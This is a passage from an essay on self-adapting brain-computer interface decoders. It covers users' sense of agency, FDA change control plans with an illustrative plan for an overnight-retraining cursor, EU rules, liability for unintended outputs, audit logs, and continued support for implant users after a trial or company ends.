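A useful device could produce this illusion by accident. Suppose a robotic hand closes whenever its camera detects a cup within reach, and a fault makes the software ignore the user's brain signal. He reaches toward a cup 20 times, 18 times to pick it up and twice to push it aside. The hand does what he wants 90% of the time, so he may feel in control on most days, although his signal doesn't affect the grip. He could discover the fault by reaching for a cup and trying not to grasp it, but he has little reason to try that while the hand seems to work.

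People may also come to see an action as their own after it happens. Schönau and colleagues describe several invented patients, including Armando, who communicates through an implant. He considers telling a visiting friend to leave and decides against it, but the device sends the message anyway. Armando knows it was a mistake. Schönau and colleagues worry that other users won't, and will come to believe they meant a signal they never endorsed because the device has already acted on it. If asked, such a user would sincerely say he intended the message. A record of what he wanted, made before the device acted, would be better evidence than his answer.

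### Do adaptive decoders reduce agency?

Goering and colleagues feared that self-adjusting devices could take people out of the loop, and it is easy to find quotations that seem to bear this out. The studies themselves provide much less support, mainly because of what their devices did:

| Study | People | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Serino and colleagues | 1 | Decoder retrained before each session, then fixed |
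| Noel and colleagues | The same man | Decoder retrained before each session, then fixed |
| Bertoni and colleagues | The same man, plus 40 healthy people | As above; mostly sham control for 30 of the healthy group, delayed feedback for the other 10 |
| Gehrke and colleagues | 10 healthy people | Classifier trained once; acts on predicted movements |
| Seizure interviews (2019) | 6 | Predicts seizures |
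| Gilbert and colleagues | 17 | Constant stimulation |
| Merner and colleagues | 52 at the start | Constant stimulation |

None of these studies compares a decoder that retrains during use with one that stays fixed. The Parkinson's patients who felt estranged had stimulators that didn't adapt, so adaptation can't have caused their estrangement. The three papers on implanted motor control describe the same man, whose years of paralysis and training may make him unusual.

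The most direct evidence of a loss of sense of agency comes from the readiness experiment, in which participants felt less in control when the device acted on a prediction than when they tapped unaided. But those participants could tap without the device. A paralysed person would compare it with not moving at all, and might gladly accept an occasional early tap. The tetraplegic man couldn't open or close his hand without the stimulator.

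There is also evidence that neural devices restore agency. The best evidence is that Merner and colleagues' patients felt more in control after surgery, because the researchers recruited patients in sequence and interviewed them before and after the operation. The study had no comparison group without surgery, so relief at having had the operation may have contributed. In interviews from 2020 that Schönau and colleagues cite, BCI users described themselves as "active operators" of their devices. People who volunteer for such trials and stay in them are probably more satisfied than those who decline or drop out.

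Some philosophers would object to treating help from a device as a loss. *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency* (2021) takes a relational view, as Goering and colleagues do, and adds that users need skills for noticing how a device influences them, including listening to people who know them well.

A decoder can make users feel more in control while reducing their causal control, so a study would have to measure both. Tesink and colleagues give the reverse example of a Parkinson's patient who can do more with her implant but feels alienated from it.

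A fair test would give the same people a fixed decoder and an adaptive one for several weeks each, in random order and without telling them which was which. For a cursor, the software could reverse or ignore a small share of movements, with users' prior consent, and ask them right after a movement whether it was theirs. The share of normal movements they claimed as their own would measure how much control they felt. The difference between that share and the share of altered movements they claimed would measure how well they could still tell when the cursor had stopped following them. If adaptation increased users' sense of control but reduced this difference, they would be happier with the decoder but worse at catching its mistakes.

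## Rules for a medical device whose decoder keeps changing

Regulators usually assess a medical device in the form its maker submits. A decoder that retrains every night may, after a year, behave quite differently from the version they assessed. Nobody could sell such a decoder if each update required a new application, but the original approval would soon mean very little if regulators ignored the updates.

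Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the US market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change. Adaptive deep brain stimulation largely avoids the problem of a changing algorithm, because the current changes all day but the rule that sets it stays the same until a clinician reprograms it. T15's decoders do change, but he uses them in a research study, not as a commercial product.

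### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, the FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

The FDA issued its current guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The previous version, which has the same title (FDA, 2024), uses the same structure and explains each part at length.

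The description should list a limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether software will make them automatically. The methods cover the data, the retraining, the tests and the way updates reach users. The maker sets the pass marks in advance. If an update fails for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker records the failure and doesn't install the update. In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

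A maker doesn't have to have a plan, and the FDA's guidance only recommends what to put in one. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, departing from it generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can seize the device or go to court.

A maker will usually need a new submission for a significant change that isn't in the plan, or for a planned change that it tests differently from how the plan describes. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, retraining enables software that detects when a patient becomes unstable to predict instability in advance. The maker can't advertise this new ability without a new submission. By the same reasoning, a company whose cursor decoder learned to predict clicks before the user attempted them would probably have to go back to the FDA before selling it as a predictor.

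The other example concerns software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker had planned the retraining but had to use a different reference standard, the measure of a correct answer, and that change alone required a new submission. For a cursor decoder, the reference standard is whatever the maker assumes the user wanted, so that assumption becomes part of what the FDA authorises.

### Learning on one person's device

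The FDA's 2024 text explicitly covers both software that updates itself and "local adaptations", which differ between clinics or individual patients. The maker should explain what justifies a local change, and the FDA suggests limiting how far automatic updates can go. The agency acknowledges that automatic updates add complexity, and encourages makers of implantable devices in particular to discuss their plans with it early.

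So a plan can cover a decoder that learns from one user, but none of the six worked examples involves such a device. The closest is the ventilator software, which its maker retrains for a group of patients at particular sites.

The FDA's advice on testing is also hard to apply to one user's decoder. The agency advises that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, but no other site has recordings of that user's brain. A maker could instead test the retraining procedure on many people before approval to show that it usually works. It could then check whether each update worked by testing it on some of that user's data held back from training.

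### A plan for a cursor that retrains overnight

Here is what a company might write for an implant whose cursor decoder retrains on guessed targets. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Every night, software refits the movement decoder on the user's own device. The click decoder and the permitted uses stay the same. No update may turn the cursor's direction by more than 15° on average. |
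| Data | At least 30 minutes of ordinary cursor use, minus any period the user asks to leave out |
| Retraining | The software infers targets from the cursor's path and fits the decoder to them. |
| Tests | In the morning, the user steers to 20 assigned targets with each decoder. The new one may be at most 10% slower than the old one, and at most 25% slower than the score from the first day. |
| Updating | The software announces the update, lets the user decline it and keeps the last five versions, which he can restore using his eyes. |
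| Impact assessment | Benefit: less calibration. Risks: learning from mistaken clicks, or a slow bias that the user corrects without noticing. Safeguards: the 15° limit, the morning test and the stored versions. |

The test needs one limit relative to the original version and another relative to the latest. If the only rule were that each nightly update could be at most 10% slower than the last, the cursor could take more than twice as long after eight nights and still pass every test. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version.

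For a cursor, beating the original decoder may prove little once the signals have drifted, as T5's had after two weeks. The plan therefore uses the original decoder's score when it was new as the baseline.

Under the FDA's scheme, declining an update and returning to an earlier version are optional features, which the 2024 text lists among questions for makers to consider. A summary of the August 2025 version by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) includes rollback plans in the monitoring that a maker should describe. For a cursor, rollback would be more useful if the user controlled it rather than the company, since the user will probably notice the problem first.

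### Would the plan test what the user wanted?

The morning test measures task accuracy by how quickly he reaches targets the software has chosen. It is a good check on whether the decoder still steers properly, but it doesn't show whether the cursor clicks by itself while he is reading, or what happens when he changes his mind.

Testing on everyday clicks could be much worse, even though it would look more realistic, because it could favour a decoder that repeats errors. Suppose a user makes 200 clicks in a day and 10 land on the wrong button because the cursor slipped. If the software treats every click as intended, a decoder that reproduced all 10 slips would score 100%, while one that went where the user wanted to go would score 95%.

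The FDA asks makers whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's own errors or positively correlated with them, and the answer would expose this problem. When clicks are the standard, the two kinds of error are strongly correlated because the same mistake produces both. A reviewer who pursued the question could insist on a better standard, but the 2024 text doesn't specifically require makers to test whether the output matched the user's intention.

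A direct test would use goals he chose himself and recorded with his eyes, as in the test suggested for the robotic arm. The software could also prompt him after a random sample of ordinary actions to say whether each was what he wanted. But if he reports no unwanted actions in 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 answers with no unwanted actions reported, or 30 weeks at ten questions a week. Makers would therefore have to pool answers from many users before approval, and then concentrate each user's questions on actions that matter, such as sending a message or moving a wheelchair.

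### What the FDA asks of implanted interfaces

A company has to test an implant on people before selling it. FDA's *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) gives nonbinding advice on these trials. The agency presents the advice as its initial thinking on a new technology.

Much of what the FDA asks for concerns hardware, such as sterility, batteries and leaks. For decoders, it asks for a description of each algorithm, including its inputs and outputs. When software controls a device such as a wheelchair or an artificial arm, the FDA also asks for a risk analysis that covers changes caused by algorithm updates. It wants makers to look for hazards that arise when a device works as specified but the user misreads it. A decoder's fluent but wrong sentence would fit that description if the user didn't notice the error.

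The agency recommends following participants for at least a year and studying implants at home, because laboratory conditions may not reveal the same risks and benefits. It recognises that daily calibration, tiredness and inconsistent performance may affect how much risk patients will accept. Companies can use patients' own reports to measure success if the questionnaire suits the condition and the device.

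Few such questionnaires are likely to cover agency well, given what researchers have studied so far. Starke (2024) reviewed 36 interview studies with users of neurotechnology and found that they concentrated on usability and relatively neglected agency and self-perception. Twenty-six of the studies concerned deep brain stimulation, and only one or two covered electrode arrays in the cortex.

In its suggested entry criteria for trials, the FDA advises companies to consider enrolling people who can communicate verbally or by typing on a computer. This makes sense for consent and safety, and it lets researchers ask participants what they meant. But it also limits what a trial can show, because people who have no other way to communicate have the most to gain from a speech implant and can't easily report its mistakes. Companies can propose different criteria if they justify them.

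### European law and UNESCO's advice

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which is binding, puts active implants in the highest risk class. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must approve changes to these implants that could affect safety or performance.

The EU's AI Act is binding too, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

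As originally adopted, the Act would suit self-updating decoders fairly well. Article 43 lets a system keep learning without a new assessment if the maker specified the changes beforehand, much as the FDA's plans do. Article 15 requires makers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later training, as mistaken clicks can. Articles 12 and 14 require automatic logs and effective human oversight.

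Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, argue that the AI Act and the EU's data protection law don't address how a language model gives meaning to neural data. They propose extra principles, including "Agency Preservation" and transparency about the model's interpretation. Their criticism seems partly right. A log could record that a sentence came out at 14:02 without recording that the language model had changed its key word. But regulators could fix that by specifying what the log must contain, without creating a new category of law.

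UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is advice to governments. It approaches agency mainly through self-determination, freedom of thought and informed consent. These principles support a user's right to refuse an update or switch off a copilot, but a company can't use them to work out how many unwanted clicks are too many.

### Who answers for an unintended output?

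Suppose a man steers his wheelchair with an implant. Its decoder updates overnight and passes every test. The next afternoon, the chair turns left when he tries to go right, and it breaks a passer-by's leg.

He didn't intend the turn and had no reason to expect it. The company followed its authorised plan, and none of its engineers chose the weights that caused the turn. His clinician hadn't touched the settings for months. If blame requires wrongdoing or carelessness, there may be nobody to blame. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz and colleagues examined this possibility, known as a responsibility gap, in 2018. Criminal law raises a further difficulty because it usually requires a voluntary bodily movement, and a person can operate a BCI without moving.

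Compensation doesn't always depend on blame. Under product liability law, a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and takes account of a product's ability to keep learning. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. With a good log, the injured person could find out whether a decoder update caused the movement that injured them.

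This reply works well for the broken leg. The user would still be responsible if he had noticed the chair veering all morning and kept using it, much as a driver would be for ignoring failing brakes. A clinician would be responsible for choosing an unsafe setting.

Suing over a device's design is harder in the United States. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks many state-law claims about its design. Patients can still sue over violations of federal requirements, so a company that departed from its change plan might be easier to sue than one that followed a poor plan.

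Product liability also leaves out many of the harms decoders can cause. The EU directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data. If a user's speech implant produces an insult to his sister and she stops visiting, he probably has nothing to claim for. He would then need a way to show her that he didn't say it, which again depends on the log.

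### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor who saw only the final output could not tell a decoder's mistake from a user's change of mind. The log would need at least the following:

| Record | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Every decoder version, with its training period and test results, including rejected updates | Whether a problem began with an update |
| The neural features that the decoder received | Whether an earlier version would have produced the same output |
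| The output before and after any language model or copilot | How much the added software changed |
| The assumed target or word for each training example, with the software's confidence | Whether the decoder learned from bad guesses |
| Deletions, ratings, refusals and switch-offs | What the user tried to correct |
| Changes of settings, and who made them | Whether the user, clinician or company was responsible |

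Storage is manageable. An implant like T15's produces two numbers for each of 256 electrodes 50 times a second. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 1.8 gigabytes in a ten-hour day. The raw voltages would take about 550 gigabytes, but an auditor would rarely need them.

The user would have reacted differently to an earlier decoder, so replaying the log is more reliable for the first moments of a mistake than for a whole afternoon.

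Privacy is the harder problem because the neural recordings might contain inner speech. The device could keep the detailed log locally, encrypted, and overwrite it after a few weeks, except for any parts the user saved. The short record of versions and settings should last much longer. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which could be too short to trace a bias that built up over a year. The log is meant to protect the user, so he should also control who can see the neural recordings, which could otherwise be used as evidence against him.

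### Monitoring after approval

Some faults will appear only after many people have used a device for years. The FDA suggests that makers track adverse events separately for each update and look for groups of patients in whom performance gets worse. It also asks how makers of diagnostic software will track errors that don't count as adverse events. Decoder errors need similar tracking, because a system that counted only injuries would miss most unwanted clicks and sentences.

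Evidence on implanted interfaces is patchy even for physical harm. Tu (2026) reviewed the safety of implants that penetrate the cortex, lie on its surface or sit in a blood vessel. The studies were small and sometimes shared participants, long-term follow-up was incomplete, and little information came from removed devices.

Studies also measured exposure in different ways, which makes their rates hard to compare. For example, two infections among ten people is a rate of 20 infections per 100 years of use if the study followed each person for one year, but only 2 if it followed them for ten.

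Tu proposes collecting a small common set of data on every implant, plus extra items for each type of implant, from before surgery until the end of use. A new problem would trigger a set procedure for confirming it, finding the cause and recording the outcome. For a decoder that retrains, finding the cause would require both brain scans and the update history, since a loss of control could come from a failing electrode or a bad update. Tu acknowledges that the scheme needs testing at several centres, and input from participants and caregivers, before it can inform formal guidance.

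The review also counts it as a harm when participants lose functions they have come to depend on. This can happen without any medical complication if the maker of the implant stops supporting it.

### When the trial or the company ends

Some patients have already lost their implants or the support for them. Second Sight, a US company, stopped supporting its retinal implants after more than 350 people had received them, and some users later had no one to repair a device that failed. In Australia, Rita Leggett had a seizure-prediction implant that she had come to regard as part of herself. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had it removed, although she wanted to keep it.

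Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, sponsors and researchers have an ethical duty to arrange, before a trial starts, for participants to keep receiving a treatment that they still need and that has proved beneficial and reasonably safe. Exceptions need an ethics committee's approval. The declaration isn't itself a law, and a bankrupt company can't pay for repairs even if it promised to. In its advice on trials of implanted interfaces, the FDA asks companies to describe any planned removal of the device, but not to say who would maintain a working implant after the study.

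Keeping the hardware may not be enough if the decoder has to keep learning. If Pun and colleagues' fixed decoder is a guide, a user whose decoder is retrained on a company's server could lose control of the device within months of the server shutting down, even with a healthy implant.

He would be much safer if recalibration ran on equipment he owned. He would also need a copy of his decoder and training data, spare parts, and permission for a hospital or another company to maintain the software. The company could deposit the code and technical documents with a third party, who would release them if the company closed, and pay into a fund for repairs and removal. He and the company should agree on all this before surgery, while he can still refuse the implant.
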